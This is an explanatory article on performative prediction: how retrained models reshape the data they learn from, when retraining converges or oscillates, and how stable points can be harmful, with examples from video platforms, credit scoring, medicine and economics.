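# Unintended stable equilibria from feedback between learning systems and their environments

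## How a learning system can shape the data it learns from

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. An algorithm finds a pattern in records of what people watched, bought or repaid, and the program uses the pattern to predict what people will do next. When people see and act on these predictions, the predictions change behaviour, and so change the records from which the program learns next. The standard theory of machine learning leaves out this feedback. It assumes that the program doesn't affect its data, which is roughly true of a weather forecast. Through the feedback, a learning system and its surroundings can push each other into a self-sustaining state, sometimes one that nobody chose.

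*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a video platform that predicts how long a visitor will watch each video and puts the videos with high predictions in prominent places on the screen. People watch a video more when it is prominent, so a video with a high prediction tends to become popular. The platform measures the error in its predictions with a loss, which could be the squared difference between predicted and actual watch time. (Systems that learn by trial and error instead have a reward, a number that training pushes up.) Using the model on real visitors is called deployment. After a few weeks, the engineers retrain by fitting a new model to the viewing logs collected under the old one, then deploy the new model. This cycle is a feedback loop because the system's outputs change the environment that supplies its later data. The logs record only total watch time, which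 depends on both the video's quality and its place on the screen, so a model fitted to them treats the effect of placement as part of the video's own appeal.

Since 2020, computer scientists have used the term performative prediction for any prediction that influences the outcome or population it is about. One system can do this in several ways at once, as when a bank scores loan applicants. A high risk score brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Customers who learn how the score works may change their payment patterns to suit it, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, and then the old link between payment patterns and default no longer holds. The bank also sees repayments only from the people it lent to, an effect that Fybish and Susnjak (2025) list as a separate kind of loop in *When Predictions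 Shape Reality*. The bank then trains its next model on a single table of past loans that reflects all three effects.

### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it pushes the outcome toward what was predicted, as with the video, and self-negating if it pushes the outcome away. For example, a navigation app's report that a side road is clear is self-negating when it leads drivers to turn into the road and jam it.

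Fybish and Susnjak discuss two hospital models, one whose predictions can make themselves true and one whose predictions can make themselves false. The first estimates a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, as predicted. The second estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon be back in hospital. A high estimate triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. In the records used for retraining, the mortality model appears right and the readmission model appears wrong, even though the readmission model's estimates helped prevent readmissions. A new readmission model trained on these records may rate the same kind of patient as low risk, the hospital may drop the follow-up care, and the readmissions return.

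It is often hard to tell in advance whether a prediction will reinforce or undermine itself. Voters who see a poll may shift toward the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or toward the trailing one (the underdog effect), and *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) reports that the published literature disagrees about how strong either effect is. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models two kinds of people: "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Trackers can cause a bank run by withdrawing their money because they expect others to do so. Hermits can cause a traffic jam when they all avoid the road where they expect others to be and end up on the same alternative.

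### Can a published prediction come true?

In 1928, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not succeed, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that made it wrong. He concluded that tools that worked for predicting natural events would fail for social ones.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied price forecasts, and Herbert Simon separately studied election polls. Both works asked whether any prediction could still come true after people had read it and reacted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the argument in its simplest form. Let the outcome be a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. Let p be the published prediction and R(p) the outcome once p is public, where R is called the response function. The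 prediction comes true if R(p) = p.

If R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the prediction never causes a jump in the outcome, then at least one prediction is correct. The gap R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, where it equals R(0), or positive at p = 1, where it equals R(1) − 1. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1. The prediction is correct wherever the gap is zero. Simon makes the same argument with a drawing. Any unbroken pencil line from the left edge of a square to the right edge that stays within the square must touch the diagonal.

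The argument also covers self-negating predictions. Suppose voters favour the underdog, so that publishing a forecast p leads to a vote share of R(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60 percent, the candidate gets 46 percent, but a forecast of 50 percent comes true. Morgenstern was right that publication changes the outcome, but this does not mean that every published forecast must fail.

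The result shows only that a correct prediction exists. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster can publish the right number only by knowing R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, which is a lot to know. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, likewise objects that the 1954 work did not explain how to find the prediction, and gives a method for learning it from observed responses, provided the forecaster may randomize. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a more general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist there, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction rests on a very narrow class of data.

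Continuity is also a restrictive assumption, because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026) stress in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that this is routine in medicine and education. For example, a clinic might treat every patient whose predicted risk is 0.5 or more, with a treatment that lowers the true risk from 0.8 to 0.2. Any prediction of 0.5 or more then leads to a true risk of 0.2, and any lower prediction leaves it at 0.8, so no prediction is correct. If the clinic refits the model after each round, its predictions will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

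### A loop with three resting points

Where correct predictions do exist there may be several, and then it matters which one the loop reaches. A small invented case shows how this works. A video app has three places on its screen. It fills each place with a certain video with probability p, where p is the share of visitors that the app predicts will watch it, and it fills each place independently. A visitor watches only if the video turns up in at least two of the three places. All three places show it with probability p³, and exactly two show it with probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives the response function:

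R(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

With a squared loss, the single number that best fits a batch of outcomes is their average. So each time the app predicts p and a share R(p) of visitors watch, retraining sets the next prediction to R(p).

A fixed point is a state that the next round of learning and response leaves unchanged. Here that means R(p) = p, which rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the app predicts that nobody, half or everybody will watch, the prediction comes true once the app acts on it. But the three fixed points behave differently under retraining, as two runs with slightly different first guesses show.

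| Round | First guess 0.45 | First guess 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.664 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 7 | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The points 0 and 1 are attracting, meaning that the loop returns to them after a small disturbance. The point 0.5 is repelling. An app that starts at exactly 0.5 stays there, but any error, however small, grows each round until the prediction reaches 0 or 1. The difference arises because, close to a fixed point, each round multiplies the distance from it by roughly the slope of R at that point. A fixed point is therefore attracting if the slope is between −1 and 1, and repelling if it is below −1 or above 1. The slope here is 6p(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle. In the table, the distance from 0.5 accordingly grows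 from 0.05 to 0.075 in the first round. In the underdog poll the slope was −0.4, so a pollster who kept publishing the last result would overshoot 50 percent on alternating sides, by less each time.

*Sociophysics* (2008) applies the same formula to voting in a hierarchy, where groups of three people each elect a representative by majority, the representatives form new groups of three, and so on upward. A party with 43 percent support at the bottom has 40 percent of the representatives one level up, then 35, 28 and 20. *Opinion Dynamics and Unifying Principles* (2022) classifies the formula's three fixed points by their slopes, as described above. Groups of even size can tie, and *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that if a shared prejudice settles the ties, the tipping point moves away from 50 percent and the opinion that the prejudice favours can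 win from a minority.

Attracting points can lie between the extremes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw. With the chosen response function, the forecast is correct at 10, 60 and 90 percent, where the function's slopes are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. If the newspaper kept revising its forecast to match the risk that the previous forecast had created, a first forecast of 55 percent would fall to 10, and one of 65 would rise to 90.

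### What makes an equilibrium unintended

An unintended stable equilibrium is an attracting fixed point that no designer chose as a goal. It belongs to the learning system and its environment together, because neither would settle there alone. The low forecast of 10 percent keeps the bank's depositors calm, and their calm keeps the forecast low.

An equilibrium is unintended if the designers were not aiming for it, whether or not it is harmful. Kehrenberg and colleagues use a running example in which some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give those pupils extra help. The district wants these predictions to turn out wrong. If the feedback loop stabilizes with those pupils graduating, the predictions have greatly influenced the outcome, but it is still the outcome the district intended.

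The video app's loop, by contrast, settles on a prediction of 0 or 1, and both predictions have zero loss because visitors then behave as predicted. The designers wanted to find out which videos people like, but their system turns a first guess of 0.45 into a flop and a first guess of 0.55 into a hit, even if the two videos are equally good. Nobody had to make a decision that looked important to produce this result. An engineer who rearranges the screen is unlikely to think of that as choosing an equilibrium, but if visitors watched whenever the video appeared in at least one place instead of two, R(p) would be 1 − (1 − p)³, the point 0 would become repelling, and every video with a first guess above zero would end as a hit.

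Such a state can also last a long time without anyone noticing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a model at a fixed point of retraining to an echo chamber, because the data collected while it is in use never contradict it. For example, nothing in the flop's viewing log shows that it could have been a hit.

### Kinds of evidence

Research on these loops uses four kinds of evidence, each suited to different questions. A proof, such as the one from 1954, covers every case that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show whether a real platform or electorate meets them. In a simulation, the researcher writes both the learner and its environment, and can therefore restart the loop from many initial guesses or cut it to see what changes. This makes simulation useful for finding out what a mechanism can do. But the researcher also has to assume how people respond, and the result is only as good as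 that assumption.

Experiments measure how real people or real models respond to predictions, rather than guessing. If the researcher assigns predictions at random and behaviour differs between the groups, the predictions caused the difference. Most experiments are short, though, and a feedback loop may need many rounds of retraining before it settles.

Observing deployed systems provides data on a larger scale and over more years than experiments do, but the same record can fit more than one explanation. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, give the example of a shop whose software predicts that an item will run out. The shop restocks early, the shortage never comes, and recorded sales stay flat. Demand may have been steady all along, or the early order may have hidden its volatility. Recording the forecast and the order alongside the sales would show that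 the shop intervened. Xie and colleagues argue that learning what would have happened otherwise requires more evidence, for example a defensible model of how demand changes or a period in which the shop deliberately varied its orders.

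## Theory of retraining: when a system settles and when it does not

The video app's loop used a single number, the predicted share of visitors who watch. Most deployed models have many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and can change both who appears in the data and what those people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) set out a general theory of such loops and gave the field its name. Later work on retraining mostly uses its definitions.

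### The 2020 framework

Write θ for the list of a model's parameters, and z for one record in the data, such as a borrower's details together with whether the loan was repaid. The distribution map is a rule D(θ) that gives the data that appear when the model with parameters θ is deployed. In ordinary machine learning D(θ) is the same for every θ. Write ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on one record. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it induces:

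PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ)

The symbol θ appears twice on the right because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models, so engineers testing for optimality have to evaluate each model on the data it would induce. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it induces. Engineers can test for stability by holding those data fixed and comparing every other model on them.

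Stability is much easier to check than optimality, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. To check stability, engineers deploy the model, collect data, refit, and see whether they get the same model back. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would need to know how the environment responds to every model they could have deployed instead. Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that in this framework the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. This leaves out, for example, viewers whose tastes reflect years of earlier recommendations.

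Retraining replaces θₜ with θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), the model with the lowest loss on data from D(θₜ). The performatively stable models are exactly the fixed points of G. But a fixed point can be repelling, as 0.5 was in the video app, so a model can be performatively stable even though retraining never leads to it.

### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias depends partly on what the forecaster predicts. Each coin carries a mark X, which is either +1 or −1, and it lands heads with probability

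1/2 + μX + εθX

The forecaster predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX and picks θ between 0 and 1 to minimize the squared error. The mark's effect is μ and the forecast's effect is ε. Suppose both are 0.2. If θ is 0, coins marked +1 land heads 70 percent of the time, and each increase of 0.1 in θ adds two percentage points.

The best fit to a batch of tosses is the observed frequency of heads, so retraining sets θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.2θₜ. Starting from 0, this gives 0, 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, with each round shrinking the gap between θ and 0.25 to a fifth of its previous size. At 0.25 the forecasts are right, because the forecaster gives coins marked +1 a 75 percent chance of heads and 75 percent of them land heads. In general, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε).

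Even so, the forecaster could do better. Working out the average squared error gives

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

The risk is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333, where it is about 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 at the stable point. The optimal forecaster exaggerates, giving coins marked +1 an 83.3 percent chance of heads when only 76.7 percent land heads. This adds 0.0044 to the average squared error, but it also pushes the coins further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict and lowers the error by 0.0086. Researchers call it steering when a forecaster lowers its loss by changing the environment rather than by learning about it.

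Retraining undoes the steering. A forecaster who deploys 0.333 and keeps refitting gets 0.267, then 0.253, and eventually returns to 0.25. At each refit, the forecaster treats the latest tosses as fixed facts about the coins, and so corrects the exaggeration and loses the benefit of steering.

### Why retraining settles when the response is weak

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives three conditions under which retraining must settle.

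- **The loss is γ-strongly convex.** Plotted against the parameters, the loss on any record is a bowl that curves upward at a rate of at least γ. A steep bowl has a well-marked bottom, so a small change in the data moves the bottom only a little.
- **The loss is β-smooth.** The slope of the bowl changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the record. Small changes in the data therefore cannot tilt the bowl abruptly.
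- **The distribution map is ε-sensitive, with ε below γ/β.** The data move by at most ε for each unit of change in the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance. If each set of data were a pile of earth, this would be the least work, counted as amount times distance, that turns one pile into the other.

If all three conditions hold, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. If we define ρ = εβ/γ, the condition on ε becomes ρ < 1, and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ.

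The proof compares two runs of the same retraining step. Suppose the model has one parameter and the engineers could deploy either θ or θ′. Retraining would then produce a = G(θ) or b = G(θ′), respectively. The goal is to show that a and b are closer together than θ and θ′.

1. On the data from D(θ), the loss is lowest at a. The bowl curves at a rate of at least γ, so its slope at b is at least γ|a − b| in size.
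2. On the data from D(θ′), the loss is lowest at b, so the slope at b is zero.
3. Both slopes are taken at the same model, b, and differ only because the data differ. The data differ by at most ε|θ − θ′|, and each unit of difference changes the slope by at most β. The two slopes therefore differ by at most εβ|θ − θ′|.
4. Together these give γ|a − b| ≤ εβ|θ − θ′|, which is the same as |a − b| ≤ ρ|θ − θ′|.

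With many parameters, the same argument applies to the slope along the line from a to b. A map that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor is called a contraction. The Banach fixed-point theorem says that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. If ρ is 0.5, for example, each change of model is at most half as large as the one before, so the models converge to a limit. There cannot be two fixed points, because retraining would have to leave both in place and also bring them closer together.

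For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals ε, which is 0.2. This is the factor of one fifth seen in the run. For the video app, the slope of the response function reaches 1.5 in the middle, so ρ is 1.5 and the theorem does not apply. When ρ is below 1, a system ends up at the same point whatever its first guess, but the video app has three fixed points and where it ends up depends on its first guess.

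The theorem assumes that engineers see the whole distribution D(θ), but in practice they only have a sample. Perdomo and colleagues show that with enough records per round, and with ε below half the earlier limit, retraining gets close to the stable model and then very probably stays close. The number of records needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each record, so the guarantee is weak when records contain many measurements.

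"Performative Prediction" also proves that any stable model is within 2Lε/γ of any optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. The two are therefore close when the response is weak, as in the coin example, where they are 0.083 apart. When the response is strong, a stable model can even have the highest performative risk of any model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrated the theorem by simulating a bank that scores loan applicants. They used 18,357 real credit records and assumed that applicants would adjust three of the ten measurements, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. When the bank retrained on the adjusted records, its model settled within a few rounds if applicants adjusted little and failed to settle if they adjusted a lot. In a variant where the bank took only one small step toward the best model in each round,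 the loop still settled at low sensitivities, even though every sensitivity tested was above the limit in the corresponding theorem. So ρ < 1 guarantees settling, but a loop may settle without it.

### When the response is strong

Hardt solves the case where outcomes depend linearly on predictions. Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes people will watch a video, measured relative to the average video. The video's quality alone puts it 10 minutes above average, and each predicted minute adds c minutes of actual watching. With a squared loss, retraining sets the next prediction to 10 plus c times the last one, so each round multiplies the error by c.

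| c | First five predictions | Stable point | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 20 | Settles |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | 6.67 | Settles, overshooting each time |
| 1 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | None | Grows steadily |
| 1.5 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | −20 | Grows ever faster |
| −1.5 | 0, 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25 | 4 | Swings ever wider |

As before, retraining settles only if the slope, here c, is between −1 and 1. The last two rows have a stable point, but retraining moves away from it. When c is 1.5, that point is also absurd, since a good video would be 20 minutes below average. No audience watches for an unlimited time, so the straight line must bend somewhere, and the loop may settle at a point that this model doesn't contain.

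If the straight line holds, engineers can work out c without waiting for the loop to settle. In the top row, the prediction rises by 10 minutes and then by 5, so c is 0.5 and the loop will settle at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. Hardt shows that two rounds are enough for this calculation even when retraining would never converge. The method fails if quality or c changes between rounds, because the engineers can't tell such a change from the effect of their model.

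Hardt also lets the environment drift. If the size of c always stays below some fixed limit less than 1, the effect of the first guess fades away, but the predictions keep changing with the environment. If people's viewing habits repeated every year, the predictions would settle into a yearly cycle.

Weak influence alone does not guarantee settling either, because the shape of the loss also matters. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of their three conditions is dropped, there is a loop that never settles. In one of their examples, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is proportional to yθ. For a fixed y, this loss is a straight line in θ. If θ starts above zero, y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Moving there makes y negative, so the next retraining chooses θ = 1. The model then jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is,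 although θ = 0 is performatively stable.

Common losses can fail the curvature condition as well. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that neither of the two most widely used losses, squared loss and log loss, is strongly convex for every record unless engineers add a penalty (regularization). For instance, one borrower's record is not enough to separate the effects of income and age, so the loss on that record is flat in some direction.

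It is uncertain how often real systems have ρ below 1. Hardt argues that a model's influence is a main effect in practice, not a small correction, and Farina and Perdomo call the theorem's restrictions on influence "patently false in practice". Measuring ρ directly is difficult because ρ depends on how far the data would move under models that nobody has deployed.

### Decisions that use cutoffs

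The condition on sensitivity also rules out jumps in how outcomes respond to the model, which decisions with cutoffs can produce. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1 that predicts an outcome. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2, and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

This is the clinic's problem in the case where the treatment always works and untreated patients always fall ill. Each refit is correct for the data the engineers have, but every prediction is then wrong by 1, so the squared loss is 1 in every round, the worst possible. A forecaster who never retrained and always predicted 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4, the lowest a single model can achieve.

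Jumps at a cutoff also occur in practice. Public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed level, and Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work that found a jump in graduation at that level. They also cite examples from medicine and online search.

The distribution map can be continuous even when people act on a cutoff, because the theorem concerns how the data change for the whole population when the model changes a little. Suppose a school system has 1,000 pupils with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Lowering every score by 0.01 moves about ten pupils across the cutoff, and a change half as large moves about five, so the population responds smoothly. But if 300 pupils have almost the same score because the model barely distinguishes between them, a tiny change can move all 300 at once. Cutoffs are therefore most troublesome for coarse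 models and for models flexible enough to fit each kind of pupil separately, since each kind then has its own version of the alternating loop.

### How hard is it to find a stable point?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the environment's response to the model has no jumps, the parameters stay within a bounded range and the loss is convex, however strong the response is. This extends the 1954 result on published forecasts to models with many parameters. Plain retraining may fail to find the stable model, but a better method might find it.

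Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be hard to find. In a typical one, you are given an enormous network of one-way paths that never branch or merge, and the start of one path, and have to find an end. That path must end, because the network is finite and the path can't rejoin itself, but following it step by step may take longer than any computer could run. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class. They include finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No known method solves PPAD-complete problems quickly in all cases, and Anagnostides and colleagues consider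 it unlikely that one exists.

Their proof hides other hard problems inside a retraining loop. Take any continuous map T whose fixed point is hard to find, and suppose people respond to a model x in such a way that retraining gives

G(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

where λ is a small positive number. Each round moves the model a small part of the way from x toward T(x). The model stays put only if T(x) = x, so a stable model is exactly a solution to the hard problem. And because λ is small, G hardly stretches distances at all, which keeps ρ close to 1.

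The value of ρ at which finding a stable point becomes hard depends on the tolerance, meaning how far from exact stability the answer may be. With a tolerance of 0.001, the problem is hard in general at a ρ of about 1.07, even with a squared loss and a linear response. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a fast method that works when ρ exceeds 1 by a much smaller margin, so there is a narrow range in which plain retraining may fail but other methods still work.

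A further proven limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. If the only way to learn about the environment is to deploy a model and see what retraining gives, the number of rounds needed to find even an approximately stable model can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Engineers who retrain repeatedly are doing this search, whether or not they intend to, so some loops just past the threshold must run for an enormous number of rounds before they settle, or never settle.

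These worst-case results show that no method of this kind works quickly for every loop, but the loops in the proof were built to be difficult, and loops with real audiences may be much easier. Finding a rough answer is hard only when there are many parameters, but Anagnostides and colleagues prove that two are enough to make the problem hard if the tolerance is extremely small. With one parameter and a continuous response, engineers could find a stable point by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the range and keeping the half where the correction changes direction.

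### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo avoid both the jumps and the hardness by letting the learner choose at random among several models. A mixture assigns a probability to each model, and it is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. For the Wisconsin schools, stability would mean that when the model in use is drawn at random, no fixed model would have predicted the resulting graduations better on average.

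They show that no-regret learning, a method for making repeated decisions without assuming anything about what comes next, produces such mixtures. In each round the learner picks a model, then sees the data and its loss. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen with hindsight and judged on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round shrinks to zero. For example, online gradient descent takes a small step downhill on the latest loss and makes the steps smaller over time. If the loss is convex, the algorithm's average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

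The term "no-regret" is somewhat misleading, because a learner with no regret can still have a high loss. Regret compares models only on the data that actually arose, not on the better data that another model might have brought about. Stability is defined by the same comparison, which is why no-regret learning leads to stable mixtures but not necessarily to optimal ones.

Farina and Perdomo prove that if an algorithm with no regret runs for T rounds, the mixture that gives equal probability to each of its T models is stable to within the average regret. This holds for any distribution map, including ones with jumps. The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary rival model:

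1. In round t, the learner deploys θₜ and sees a record drawn from D(θₜ). Averaged over the rounds, the learner's loss on these records exceeds the rival's by at most the average regret.
2. Stability concerns expected losses over D(θₜ), not losses on the single record that happened to turn up. But the learner fixed θₜ before the record was drawn, so luck is as likely to favour the learner as the rival, in the sense that its expected effect in each round is zero. (Mathematicians call such a sequence of fair bets a martingale difference sequence.)
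3. The luck therefore averages out, and the mixture's expected loss exceeds the rival's by at most the average regret.

The argument doesn't depend on how people respond to the model, because no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees the model first and then picks the worst possible data. A population that reacts to the model cannot produce worse data than that opponent.

The alternating example shows what the mixture looks like. Suppose the engineers fit each new model to all the outcomes so far, not just the latest. Starting from a prediction of 1, their predictions are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429, ..., approaching 0.5. The outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1. The best fixed prediction for these outcomes is 0.5, which has an average loss of 0.25, and the learner's average loss approaches that value. The mixture is therefore nearly stable, and in this example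 it is also nearly optimal.

But the system has not settled on any single model. If the engineers stopped at exactly 0.5, every later outcome would be 0, and refitting to the new data would move the model to 0. A stable mixture is weaker than an attracting fixed point because it is a balance over many rounds or random draws, during which the models and the people they affect can keep changing. The theorem also doesn't determine which mixture a learner will reach if there are several.

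Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common learning methods do not cause runaway loops. This explanation applies to methods that change the model less and less as data accumulate, but not to a company that discards old records and refits to the latest batch. That company is running the original retraining rule, which alternates forever in the example above. The result also covers settings that the 2020 theorem does not. If the models of any number of companies influence the same people, and each company uses a no-regret algorithm, the joint record of their models is a stable mixture. A similar guarantee holds when people respond to the whole history of models, not just the current one.

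Convexity remains essential. A later paper, Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, gives a loop with a non-convex loss in which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4. The outcome always equals the deployed prediction, and the loss is 1 minus the squared distance between prediction and outcome, so predictions further from the outcome have lower loss. Any mixture therefore has a loss of exactly 1, but on the outcomes it produces, at least one of the fixed predictions 0 and 1 has a loss at least 1/4 lower. Neural network losses are also non-convex in the parameters, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them.

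The same paper gives a short argument that stable mixtures exist. It uses a game in which one player picks a mixture and an opponent picks a rival model to beat it. If the opponent had to move first, the player could copy the rival and tie. The minimax theorem implies that the order of moves does not change the value of such a game when the loss is convex. So even when the player moves first, some mixture holds every rival to a tie, or as close to one as desired.

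### How many models must be deployed?

Building a mixture from a no-regret algorithm requires engineers to deploy every model in it, and deployment can be the slow part. Farina and Perdomo describe a large platform that collects hundreds of thousands of records a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With online gradient descent, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of deployments needed for the guarantee.

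Their later method needs roughly d log(1/δ) deployments, ignoring further logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters and δ is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total. The method keeps track of a region of possible models and deploys one from the middle. The engineers use the resulting data to find which way the loss slopes at that model, then cut away the part of the region that lies uphill. They repeat this until the region is small enough. A computer then works out how much probability to give each model already deployed, which requires no further deployments.

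Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better when the tolerance is very small compared with 1/d. The saving is greatest for models with few parameters and strict accuracy requirements. For a model with a million parameters, d log(1/δ) is more releases than any platform could make. If a rough answer is enough, the older approach can need fewer releases.

If the response is weak, with ρ at most 1, the engineers can use a single model instead of continuing to choose at random. Farina and Perdomo show that averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture, weighted by their probabilities, produces a model that is stable to within the same tolerance. This works even when ρ is exactly 1, where plain retraining can fail, provided that the parameters stay within a bounded range.

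## Theory of outcomes: how a stable point can be a bad one

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces, but engineers don't see the data another model would have produced if they had deployed it instead. So, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, they can't use the data they have to refute the stable model, even when another would have had a much lower loss in use.

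*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of the harm this can hide. A hypothetical medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It uses tumour growth rate to predict each patient's chance of surviving six months, and treats only those with a good chance. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, who have a worse outlook but would have benefited from treatment because their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

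In an invented example, half of a centre's patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 percent of the slow group and 50 percent of the fast group survive six months. Without it, 70 percent of the slow group and 30 percent of the fast group would survive. The centre fits a model to the outcomes under radiotherapy, then treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 60 percent. The fast group no longer gets treated, and overall survival falls from 60 to 50 percent. Yet the model gets better at distinguishing survivors from non-survivors. The chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-survivor (counting a tie as half) rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Refitting the model lowers the prediction for fast tumours from 50 to 30 percent, so the same patients go untreated and every later refit returns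 the same model.

The centre could have kept survival at 60 percent, with the same number of treatments, by treating only the fast tumours. It can't learn this from its new records, because they include no treated patient with a fast tumour. Someone who compared them with the old records would at least notice the drop in survival, but a centre that refits to the latest batch and checks only accuracy would not.

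### Self-confirming equilibrium

Economists described this kind of trap long before the work on performative prediction. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) studies games in which each player makes the best choice given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but can be wrong about situations that never arise. However often the players repeat the game, they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs.

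Fudenberg and Levine call such untested false beliefs "superstitions". *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009) contrasts them with ordinary policy mistakes. A government that tries something new because of a false belief gets evidence that the belief was wrong, but one that avoids trying something because of a false belief may never get that evidence.

QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, an online economics lecture based on work by Thomas Sargent, gives a numerical example. (It uses the term a little more loosely than game theorists do.) A government wants to keep the average of U² + y² low, where U is unemployment and y is inflation, both in percent. Unemployment averages 5 percent when inflation matches what the public expected, and one point less for each point of inflation above that. The public forecasts policy correctly, so no policy can surprise it on average,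 and unemployment averages 5 percent whatever the government does. The best policy is therefore zero inflation.

But the government leaves expectations out of its model and fits a straight line to past unemployment and inflation. Suppose it starts at the best policy. Inflation still varies a little by chance, and unemployment is a point lower whenever inflation is a point higher, so the fitted line is U = 5 − y. On this line, U² + y² is lowest at y = 2.5, so the government aims for 2.5 percent inflation. The public comes to expect that, unemployment goes back to 5, and the next fitted line is U = 7.5 − y. Now the best choice appears to be 3.75 percent. The next targets are 4.38 and 4.69, and they keep approaching 5. There the fitted line is U = 10 − y, and the best point on it is 5 percent inflation, which the government already has.

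At this resting point the government's line correctly describes everything the government observes. The government's only mistake, as QuantEcon explains, is to assume that the public would expect the same inflation under a different policy. The resting point also depends on how the government fits the line. If it predicts inflation from unemployment and then solves the fitted equation for unemployment, the chance variation in unemployment makes the trade-off look twice as good, and inflation settles at 10 percent. Both resting points are attracting.

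### When the truth is not among the candidates

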